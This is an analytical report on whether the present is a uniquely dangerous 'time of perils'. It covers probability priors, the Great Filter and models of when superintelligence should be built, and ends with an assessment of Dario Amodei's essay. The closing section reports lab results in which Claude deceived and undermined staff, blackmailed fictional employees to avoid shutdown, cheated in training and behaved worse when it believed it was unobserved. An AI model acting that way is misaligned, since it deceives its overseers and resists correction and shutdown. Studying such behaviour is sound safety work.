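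Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. If we know N, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1/N. If we don't, the right figure is E(1/N), the average of 1/N over all the possibilities. Using 1/E(N) instead, which averages the population first, can give a very different answer.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90 per cent chance that a trillion trillion people will follow. If N is measured in millions of people, 1/E(N) is about one in a million trillion. But E(1/N) is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times as large.

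This correction supports the hinge view less than it seems to. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 chance comes from the case in which humanity dies out, so that few other people could be the most influential. If our descendants do fill the galaxy, the chance is as tiny as MacAskill said. But the correction does show that an argument from random sampling can't establish that we are safe. If there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction and people can reduce it, they have a great deal of influence, however improbable that seemed beforehand.

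Mogensen also doubts the argument from the trend, because he can't tell where MacAskill draws the line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment. Yet he allows that somebody in 1600 might have had real influence by shaping religious values that lasted for centuries, which looks much like recruiting. A donor needs to know how spending compares with investing today. If both have become more valuable at the same rate, the rise in influence is no reason to prefer investing.

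### Priors that favour early times

Ord disagrees with MacAskill mainly about the prior, the probability we should start from before considering the evidence. Extinction and lock-in can happen only once, and either would prevent any later century from being decisive. Ord therefore argues that the prior should favour early centuries.

He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n periods and we know nothing else about its likelihood, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it happens in the next. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years, because more people means more chances for something decisive to happen. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to roughly 1 in 20.

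The answer depends heavily on the choice of prior. The last column below assumes that our evidence is 100 times as likely if this is the decisive century as if it is not.

| Prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each of a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 4.8% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

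In the second row, for example, the odds start at 1 to 2,001. The evidence multiplies them by 100, which makes them 100 to 2,001, or a probability of 4.8 per cent.

MacAskill objects that Ord's method depends too much on where one starts counting. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 20,000 if we count from the first members of the genus *Homo*, but more than one in three if we count from the first atomic test. The earliest humans, using the same rule, would have concluded that they were probably living at the decisive moment. MacAskill adds that nobody would use such a rule to estimate their chance of being the funniest person who will ever live. Ord replies that extinction prevents later turning points, whereas a funny person doesn't prevent funnier people from being born later.

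The rows also measure slightly different things. Ord estimates the chance that something decisive happens this century, whether or not anyone could influence it. His reason for favouring early times is good, but the rule doesn't determine how much to favour them. The answer can range from 0.01 to 84 per cent depending on the prior, so choosing a prior can't replace examining the dangers themselves.

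Buck Shlegeris, in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that MacAskill should be surprised that we live so early in history, rather than that we live at its most influential time. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, we are among the first hundred billion or so, a coincidence with odds of about one in ten trillion. If a tenth of the people born so far are alive today, being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being so early. Anyone who rejects such coincidences should conclude that we aren't early, either because humanity has no long future or because we are living in a simulation.

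Once we accept that we are early, it is much less surprising that our time matters. A small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than one spread across many star systems, and dangerous inventions may well come before the ones that protect us from them. Shlegeris adds that anyone who thinks the present is typical should expect a short future. If every century carried even the 0.1 per cent risk he suggests for nuclear weapons alone, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand centuries.

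He also points out that the random-sampling argument does not support patient giving. If money can grow for thousands of years, the people who can invest it first have far better opportunities than nearly everyone after them. An argument that we can't be so special would therefore rule out our having enormous influence through investing as well as spending.

### Growth that can't continue

Some arguments that our time is unusual don't depend on a choice of prior. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2 per cent a year, doubling every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He concludes that growth will stagnate, collapse or explode. Explosive growth would reach the limits much sooner,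 since the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years.

Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* addresses some readers' objection that creative people might go on improving life without using more materials. Happiness can't be measured in atoms, so a limit on economic value is hard to prove. The limit on energy is firmer, and Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year would require the entire output of the galaxy's stars within about 2,500 years.

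So unless growth repeatedly reverses, this is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. MacAskill accepts much the same reasoning and considers it the best argument for the hinge hypothesis. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential century is one of those 80, and each of them is equally likely, this century's chance is 1 in 800, or about 0.13 per cent. That is near the bottom of MacAskill's range, but more than a thousand times what it would be if a million centuries were all equally likely to be the most influential.

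Rapid growth makes our time unusual without making it dangerous, and the end of growth would not remove state risks such as nuclear war. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports the belief that great change is coming, but not premise 2.

Karnofsky needs further arguments for his larger claim that this could be the most important century of all. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century* objects that his criteria are too vague for a critic to show that the century fails to meet them. It also repeats Philip Trammell's warning about arguments with many plausible steps. If most readers reject a step, but different readers reject different ones, those who accept every step will find that nearly everyone sides with them against any particular sceptic's objection. They may then feel very confident even though most people who examined the argument rejected it.

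### The silence of the sky

If other civilisations had passed through a similar period, their fate might show how unusual ours is. The economist Robin Hanson considered why we see none in a 1998 essay, "The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?". A lifeless planet has to go through many stages to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly among the stars, including reproducing molecules, complex cells, animals with large brains and our present stage. Since we see no civilisation that has completed them all, Hanson argued that at least one must be extremely hard to get through, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. We have been lucky if it is behind us, but if it is still ahead, almost every civilisation like ours fails before it spreads among the stars.

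Suppose the galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, none of which has produced a civilisation that we can see. If one planet in a million reaches our stage, about 10,000 civilisations have done so, and no more than about one in 10,000 can have gone on to spread. But if only one planet in 100 billion gets this far, we are probably alone, and the silence is not evidence about our prospects. Finding life on Mars that had arisen independently would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that the early stages are easy.

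The Great Filter supports bottleneck arguments less than people often assume. Ord estimates a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century. If other civilisations faced the same risk at our stage, five in six would survive it, which is too many to explain an empty galaxy. A filter just ahead of us would have to stop nearly all of them, and our chances would then be far worse than Ord or Sagan suggested.

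The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that AI is the filter. He argued that AI advances much faster than a species can settle other planets, so a civilisation may destroy itself with AI while it still lives on only one. He suggested that technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years. With Sagan's values for the other factors in the Drake equation, that lifespan would leave at most about 20 of them in the galaxy. Garrett's proposal would explain the silence, but so would many others, and he had no example of a civilisation that had died this way.

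One objection to Garrett's proposal is that a hostile AI would itself be visible. A machine that killed its makers for some goal of its own might need energy and materials as much as they did, and it could travel without air or food. If such machines were common, we should expect to see them spreading through the galaxy. The silence is therefore stronger evidence against ambitious AI than against nuclear war or disease as the usual end of civilisations. A defender of the proposal could reply that the machines break down or never leave home, but this would have to be true in almost every case.

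In a 2022 paper on technosignatures, the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues warned against inferring the lifetimes of other civilisations from our own case. We have been sending radio signals for little more than a century, and our history isn't finished. If we guess from our own troubles that civilisations are short-lived, and cite that guess as evidence that we are in danger, our argument is circular.

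### The doomsday argument

A related argument uses only our position among all human beings, without reference to aliens. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) gives an example in which either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live. Suppose you are initially 95 per cent confident in the larger number, and then learn that you are roughly the 60 billionth person to be born. A person chosen at random is 1,000 times as likely to hold that place if the total is 100 billion. The odds in favour of the larger number therefore fall from 19:1 to 0.019:1, and you should now be 98 per cent confident that humanity will end soon.

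Most people reject this, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. One reply is that you were also 1,000 times as likely to exist at all if there are 1,000 times as many people. This principle, the self-indication assumption, restores the original 95 per cent exactly. But it has its own absurd consequences. Bostrom imagines two theories of physics, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepted the principle could conclude, without any experiment, that the theory with more observers was almost certainly true.

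Bostrom himself objects that the answer depends on whom we count, for example whether we include Neanderthals or digital minds. Mogensen is less troubled by this, since all reasoning from frequencies requires choosing a group. He instead rejects the original argument on the grounds that your birth rank adds no evidence once you have accounted for where you are in space and time.

But Mogensen then offers a version that he thinks still works, based on importance instead of birth order. If humanity gets through the time of perils, the people alive during it will probably be among the most important 0.01 per cent who ever live. If humanity dies out, they will be in the top 10 per cent, which is much less remarkable. Our apparent importance is therefore evidence that we will not get through. He argues that the self-indication assumption can't cancel this evidence too, because it has already offset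 the evidence from our location.

The conclusion doesn't follow if we are less important than we think, perhaps because nothing we do will change the risk. Mogensen leans towards this answer, which would make premise 4 false. The answer preserves humanity's prospects, but it is uncomfortable because it gives no reason why any particular precaution would fail. Evidence about treaties and safety tests is a better guide to whether they reduce the danger than an abstract ranking of everyone who will ever live.

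### Earlier warnings

MacAskill's 2019 essay also mentions technologies that people once feared too much, including trains, bicycles and nuclear power. He calls these examples anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people overreact or underreact to new technology. Warnings that humanity might destroy its own civilisation are a smaller and more relevant group.

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, many scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb campaigned to put it under international control. They warned that other countries would soon build their own bombs, that there would be no reliable defence, and that an uncontrolled arms race could end in a catastrophic war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and there is still no reliable defence against a large attack. But no nuclear war has followed, even though governments never agreed on international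 control. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow went further than the scientists and said, wrongly, that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years.

How much this record shows depends on how high the critics thought the risk was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been only about 1 in 5,000. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 44 per cent. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against people who expected one within a decade, but very weak evidence against those who feared a risk of 1 per cent a year. Even that lower risk adds up to a 63 per cent chance of war over a century.

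Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. Fear of nuclear war gave governments a reason to install hotlines and negotiate treaties. If these measures worked, the scientists' forecast failed partly because people believed it. The absence of a war can't show how much precautions helped, how much was luck, and how much the danger had been overestimated.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100 without a severe setback. It is too early to say whether he was right. Even on his estimate, assuming constant risk, civilisation had an 85 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Someone who initially gave equal weight to his forecast and to a forecast of no danger should therefore still give his about 46 per cent.

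Rees also made a bet that was easier to check, that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Covid-19 harmed far more people than that, but he was right only if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which is still in dispute.

Such a record is even less informative about a step risk. If the main danger comes with the first superintelligent AI, which nobody has built yet, we can learn little about it from civilisation's survival since 1945. The false alarms are still a good reason to ask for more evidence when somebody gives a confident date for disaster.

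## What the argument implies for the speed of AI development

The five premises don't determine whether it would be better to have advanced AI sooner or later. If AI would end the other dangers, each year of delay is another year in which a war or an engineered disease might destroy civilisation. But an extra year of preparation might save us if building AI is itself the greatest danger. People have cited the same period of danger to argue for racing ahead, for slowing down (as in the calls of 2026), and for speeding up some technologies while holding back others. Much of the dispute depends on how fast the other risks build up while we wait, and how fast the risk from AI falls.

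### The break-even rule

Suppose humanity faces a background hazard of b per year until somebody builds a superintelligent AI. Building it carries a step risk, p, and success ends all further danger. If somebody builds it now, the chance of survival is 1 − p. If everyone waits a year and uses the time to lower p by an amount d, humanity first has to survive the year, so the chance becomes

(1 − b)(1 − p + d)

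This is greater than 1 − p if

d > b(1 − p)/(1 − b)

Because b is small, dividing by 1 − b makes little difference, so a year's delay raises the chance of survival only if it lowers p by more than about b(1 − p). If b is 0.1 per cent and p is 10 per cent, the threshold is 0.09 percentage points, so a year of safety work that cut the risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent would justify the wait. The threshold is lower for pessimists about AI, because a catastrophe during the wait makes less difference if AI would probably have killed us anyway. If p is 90 per cent, the threshold is 0.01 percentage points.

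The evidence about b comes mostly from Ord's estimates. McAleese adds up those for natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and gets about 0.003 per cent a year. He calculates that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without much added risk. But Ord puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions higher, at about 8 per cent over the century. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.09 per cent a year, close to the 0.1 per cent in the example. The true hazard is unlikely to stay constant, and AI itself could raise it for a time.

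There is even less evidence about how fast p would fall, and nobody has measured the rate. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent risk, and that researchers would need about fifty years to make it safe, an average fall of one percentage point a year. With b at 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 0.05 points a year, so delay would remain safer unless his rate were more than twenty times too high. McAleese also expects safety research to become more useful as the first superintelligence approaches, because researchers can experiment on systems more like it. A year's delay at that stage may therefore reduce p more than a year's delay now.

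The rule also shows when to stop waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, a society that starts with a 10 per cent risk should wait about 22 years, until the risk is just under 1 per cent. If the work removes only a hundredth each year, the society should wait about ten years and then accept a risk of 9 per cent. In this model, waiting forever is best only if AI is certain to be fatal, because a constant background hazard eventually kills everyone. Someone who expects better institutions or greater wealth to remove that hazard can reasonably wait much longer.

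Several of the rule's assumptions favour haste. AI may not end every other danger, and only the part of b that it would remove counts against waiting. If AI would prevent half of the background risk, the threshold is halved. Some safety work also takes years to produce results. A ten-year project might achieve nothing in its first year and still be worth the wait if it eventually lowered p by more than about 0.9 points.

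Rivalry can make a delay harmful. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models them as players who each fear that the other will move first. If a careful company stops work and a careless one takes its place, p might rise from 10 to 12 per cent. That increase is more than twenty times as large as the reduction in p needed to justify a year's delay.

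Finally, the rule is based only on whether humanity survives. It leaves out everyone who dies of ordinary causes during the wait, and it ranks a free world and a permanent tyranny as equally good.

### Counting the people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and more advanced science might have saved many of them. Economists can compare such benefits with the risk of extinction, but the result depends heavily on whom they count and how they value a longer life.

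Clancy considers a philanthropist who wants to make science more productive at a time when biology may soon allow terrorists to design deadly viruses. His "time of perils" is narrower than the one in the rest of this report, because it begins when that ability appears and covers only biological dangers. He estimates that, through its effects on health and income, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year.

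Clancy estimates that, short of ending civilisation, scientific progress would have to kill an extra 0.15 per cent of the population each year, or about 12 million people today, to cancel this benefit. The tournament's forecasters expected far fewer deaths, although superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance, and specialists about 10 per cent, that an engineered germ would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100.

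The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. In one version of the model, the specialists' forecasts imply that faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But anyone who accepts premises 2 and 5 values the future at far more than 100 years of present welfare, so for them, siding with the superforecasters may not settle whether faster science is a mistake. Clancy leaves out the dangers of AI because companies drive its progress and his subject is mainly academic science.

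The economist Charles Jones (2023) does include them in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for every year of use. An average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In the model, people should keep using the AI until that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and also appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work.

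| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

When γ is 1, people keep gaining a lot from extra wealth, so they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, they should stop after a few years. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the critical ratio falls to five, which is below six, so they should never start. Jones acknowledges that he made up both risk figures.

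In another version of the model, AI poses a risk only once, at the start. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 per cent, because people soon get nearly all the benefit that consumption can give them. But if AI also halved the death rate and so doubled life expectancy to 200 years, the limit for 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent, because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra goods do.

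Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. When Jones gives later years more weight in the infinite-consumption case, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation benefits too. His model contains no other existential risk, so those generations face none once the AI has succeeded.

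Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he notes that many people would disagree. He also assumes that waiting cannot make the AI safer. Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (2024). In 2025 Houlden found that his program had missed some of the best answers, and the corrected version favours a pause in certain cases.

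### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. They can expect to live another 40 years on average, which he represents as a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and therefore a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk x of killing everyone gives an average of 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

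The result is more useful when people can also choose to wait. Bostrom's condition for waiting is nearly the same as the break-even rule, with the ordinary death rate in place of the existential hazard. If m₀ is the death rate before a successful launch and m₁ the rate afterwards, a short delay helps when p is falling each year by more than

m₀(1 − p) − m₁

If p is 10 per cent, this is about 2.2 percentage points a year, or about 24 times the threshold for humanity's survival. The table compares the best delay on each view. The last column uses the same formula, but with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and survival as the only aim.

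| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | 16 years |
| 20% | A hundredth | None | 79 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | A half | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | A tenth | 14 years | 42 years |

The long delays in the last column rest on the optimistic assumption that safety research keeps succeeding at the same rate for decades. Still, the columns differ so much that the choice of whom to count matters more than most disagreements about the risk. In 2003, Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made humanity safer.

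People alive today would not agree on a launch date either. By the same formula, someone with ten years to live should want to delay the launch only while a 10 per cent risk is falling by at least about 9 points a year, whereas a fall of 1.2 points a year is enough for someone with seventy years left. Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

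He tests many variations. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the delays grow, and if the risk is also at least 50 per cent and safety does not improve, they should never launch. A better life after the launch usually shortens the delay. The most important variation lets safety research speed up once researchers have the finished system. In one scenario, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve, after which progress slows. If the system already exists and the risk is 20 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years.

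Bostrom concludes that if the system is still ten years away and society can hurry, society should build it immediately and then pause for those 1.3 years, or be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying makes sense only because he assumes that research on the finished system will be much more productive than earlier research. If a dangerous system could deceive its testers or escape before they had finished, the pause would add to the risk. Bostrom also finds that using safety tests to decide when to deploy works better than fixing a date in advance, provided that people are willing to delay when a system fails.

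The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, criticises *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader of the LessWrong version complained that people would quote the paper's comparison of AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease and forget how much the calculation leaves out. Bostrom apparently replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow moral view all things considered, but that it might form part of a better one.

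That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy. Most people care more about the living than about the distant future, and a policy that ignored 170,000 deaths a day would be hard to justify to them. But they usually care about their grandchildren and humanity's survival too, and the 97 per cent figure gives no weight to anyone born later. In a note added to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

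### Changing the order of inventions

People who disagree about how fast AI should develop may still agree on which technologies should come first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that add to existential risk, and to speed up the ones that protect us. For example, governments could pay for better air filters and disease detectors before cheap virus design becomes common, or for AI safety research before much stronger AI is built. In the break-even rule, such work lowers b or p, and it can go ahead without agreement on when superintelligence should arrive.

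A more daring version, which McAleese calls reordering, is to build AI early so that it can deal with the other dangers. If AI carries a 10 per cent risk and the other new technologies carry a combined 8 per cent, facing the others first and AI afterwards gives a total risk of about 17 per cent. If an aligned AI comes first and prevents the other risks, the total is 10 per cent. But the benefit disappears if hurrying raises the risk from AI above 17 per cent, which could easily happen if researchers lost ten or twenty years of preparation. McAleese would prefer to delay the other dangerous technologies too, so that AI could come first without being developed any earlier.

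In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He noted that military secrecy rarely kept a discovery from others for more than about five years, and thought that any division into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten years. AI has the same problem, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and attracts more investment. Clancy replies that a lead of a few years could be very valuable if AI that transforms society is near. Von Neumann's estimate is therefore less discouraging than it sounds, if defenders use the time well.

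Slowing AI without slowing progress in chips could also create what researchers call a hardware overhang. If chips kept improving during a pause, many more groups could afford to build a superintelligence when it ended. McAleese fears that these would include small teams with no safety staff, and that in the worst case anyone could do it on a home computer. He considers having large companies spend heavily to keep using the most advanced hardware, but this might make superintelligence arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research. Slowing chip progress as well would avoid the overhang, although manufacturers have strong reasons to resist.

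### Ending the acute risk period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded, used the term "acute risk period" for the years in which any new AI project might destroy the world. It once hoped to end this period by building the first aligned AI and having it do something large enough to prevent anyone from building a deadly rival. People in the field call such a step a pivotal act. Humanity could then take its time deciding what to do next, so the AI would not need to create a perfect society.

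A limited task may be easier to make safe than a general instruction to improve the world. But stopping every rival project on Earth is a huge exercise of power, and a government that expected this might attack the laboratory first. If the people in charge were mistaken about their AI's goals, they would also have given a hostile system the abilities it needed to pursue them.

By 2024 MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and turned to campaigning for an international halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a worldwide treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically enhanced scientists might one day be able to build it safely.

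Given their view of the risk, the break-even rule easily justifies a halt. If p is 95 per cent and b is 0.1 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers p by as little as 0.005 percentage points. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion for extreme cases. Even in his undiscounted model, never launching is best when the risk is 99 per cent and nothing can reduce it. He disagrees with them mainly about whether the risk is anywhere near that high and whether a halt would work as intended.

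Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, seem pointless, and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to secret programmes or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI from civilian companies to armies, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. If a temporary ban became permanent, humanity would lose the benefits.

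Bostrom is least worried by a pause in which a leading company uses its head start to take extra precautions. No government has to enforce such a pause, and it ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But leads are now only a few months long, so the pause would rarely last long enough. A government can impose a longer one, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy and abuse of power. An international agreement could also stop rivals from overtaking, but it needs inspections, and a strict worldwide regime might never end. Bostrom sees more promise in limited deals, such as one in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the data centres are idle.

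His list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but he gives no probabilities, and some of the dangers exclude each other. For example, a ban can't both collapse through cheating and last forever because nobody can cheat. Advocates of a halt can also reply that racing can go wrong in many ways too. The choice depends on how likely each failure is. The break-even rule can account for this only as a change in b or p.

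### Time to think

Ord's long reflection would begin once humanity reached existential security, and he suggests it could last for centuries if necessary. Other great projects could continue, but people would avoid irreversible decisions, such as giving distant galaxies to the first company to reach them. If humanity might last for billions of years, it would lose very little by spending a few centuries on reflection.

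The idea separates two jobs that people often expect AI to do together. A society could use AI quickly to detect diseases or verify treaties and still wait a long time before letting it redesign human life. Haste makes sense while people are in danger or dying of curable diseases, but the argument for it is much weaker after that.

Robin Hanson has objected that stopping people from taking irreversible steps would require a powerful world government, which might never give up its authority. Bostrom describes how any delay can keep getting longer, because whenever it is due to end, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little more, and their successors may feel the same. He compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water. A long reflection also needs disagreement to be useful, and a government that can forbid irreversible acts may be tempted to forbid opinions it dislikes.

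Ord's supporters can reply that the alternative is to let whoever moves fastest decide the future. Societies already guard against rushing some decisions, for example by requiring more than a simple majority to change a constitution. Similar safeguards for decisions about humanity's future would make mistakes easier to correct, though they would not guarantee a wise result. The proposal is weakest on the transition, because competing countries would have to stop competing before the reflection could begin.

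### The misuse of urgency

Leaders can misuse a bottleneck argument in good faith. Suppose a government believes that it has a 2 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by a rival, and that building superintelligence first would protect it. With p at 10 per cent, under the break-even rule, it should wait only if a year's delay lowers p by more than 1.8 points, whereas the threshold for humanity as a whole was 0.09 points. The government may therefore race when everyone would be safer if it waited. Its rival may reason in the same way, and each then makes the other's fear more realistic.

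Weapons programmes have continued after the emergencies that justified them had passed. Many scientists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. In the late 1950s, the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, but American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which helped to win support for building more.

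People on either side of the AI debate can use urgency to justify concentrating power. Someone who wants to race may argue that only one company or army can be trusted to win, while a ban may require inspectors with access to every large data centre. Inspecting a few hundred buildings is far less intrusive than the panopticon Bostrom imagined. But if better chips and algorithms eventually allowed people to build dangerous AI at home, enforcing the ban could require governments to monitor private computers.

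Bostrom also warns that campaigning for a pause could radicalise some people, even to violence, and that those who warn of catastrophe may lose credibility if none follows. Companies can also exploit urgency by arguing that safety rules would let a more dangerous competitor win.

Defenders of the argument can answer that some emergencies are real, and that keeping quiet about a danger for fear that the warning will be misused would be a kind of deception. Democracies have also given up emergency powers. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, soon after a judge criticised the police for still demanding them in peacetime. This is only partly reassuring, because the cards outlasted the war by nearly seven years in a country with free elections and independent courts.

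A belief in a unique turning point makes such corrections harder, because its supporters can say there will be no second chance. But under premise 3 the danger will be short, so the public has a reason to demand that special powers expire on a fixed date unless a legislature renews them. Anyone who wants permanent powers has to argue that safety will depend on permanent enforcement. In that case the danger has not really passed, and people would be accepting the powers for as long as civilisation lasts.

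## A worked assessment of Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"

Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began his career as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. He later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive.

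Anthropic sells the technology Amodei warns about. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, the company has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators, the first step towards selling shares to the public. A warning that AI may soon outthink Nobel laureates also works as an advertisement, and Quartz read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement". But some of the essay runs against the company's interests. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might seize power, and suggests that taxes could target them. The two state laws he supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic and spare its small competitors. His position at Anthropic is a good reason to check his evidence, but it doesn't determine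 whether the evidence is sound.

### What he expects

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a person working from home would, and can carry out tasks that take days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

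Amodei sees a "decent chance" that such a system is only one or two years away and a very strong chance that it will arrive within the next few years, though he thinks it could take considerably longer. He then asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027.

| Risk | What might happen | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Systems with strange or hostile aims take control | Train good character, study the systems' inner workings, monitor them, make companies disclose problems |
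| Misuse for destruction | An untrained person makes a biological weapon | Block dangerous answers, screen orders for DNA, develop vaccines and air purification |
| Misuse to seize power | A government uses drones and surveillance to make its rule permanent | Deny chips to China, arm democracies, forbid mass surveillance and propaganda at home |
| Economic disruption | Many people lose their jobs and a few own most of the wealth | Collect better data, reassign staff, give more to charity, tax progressively |
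| Indirect effects | Sudden changes in biology, dependence on AI, loss of purpose | Use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent problems |

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the remedies deserved more attention than the warnings. Amodei points out that the remedies conflict. Building AI slowly and carefully may let an autocracy get ahead, and a democratic government could use the weapons that would hold off the autocracy against its own citizens.

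### How dangerous the present is

Amodei's best evidence for premise 1, that the risk is unusually high now, comes from lab experiments, mostly at his own company, Anthropic. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional staff who were about to shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial traps. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain traps too, and that nobody may notice them until afterwards. In one case, in Anthropic's real training environments, Claude cheated after being told not to, and then started misbehaving in other ways.

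Safety tests may also miss the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of its tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it act as if it were not being evaluated, it behaved worse.

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas, but we can't estimate the resulting risk without a starting figure. Suppose that ten people a year try to make such a weapon and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in five years is about 5 per cent. If AI triples each person's chance, this rises to 14 per cent, and if AI also leads ten times as many people to try, to 78 per cent. Amodei worries most about the number of capable attackers. He argues that people who can make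 a plague now rarely want to, and that AI could give the skill to those who do. But he supplies none of these numbers, and he accepts that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project lasting months.

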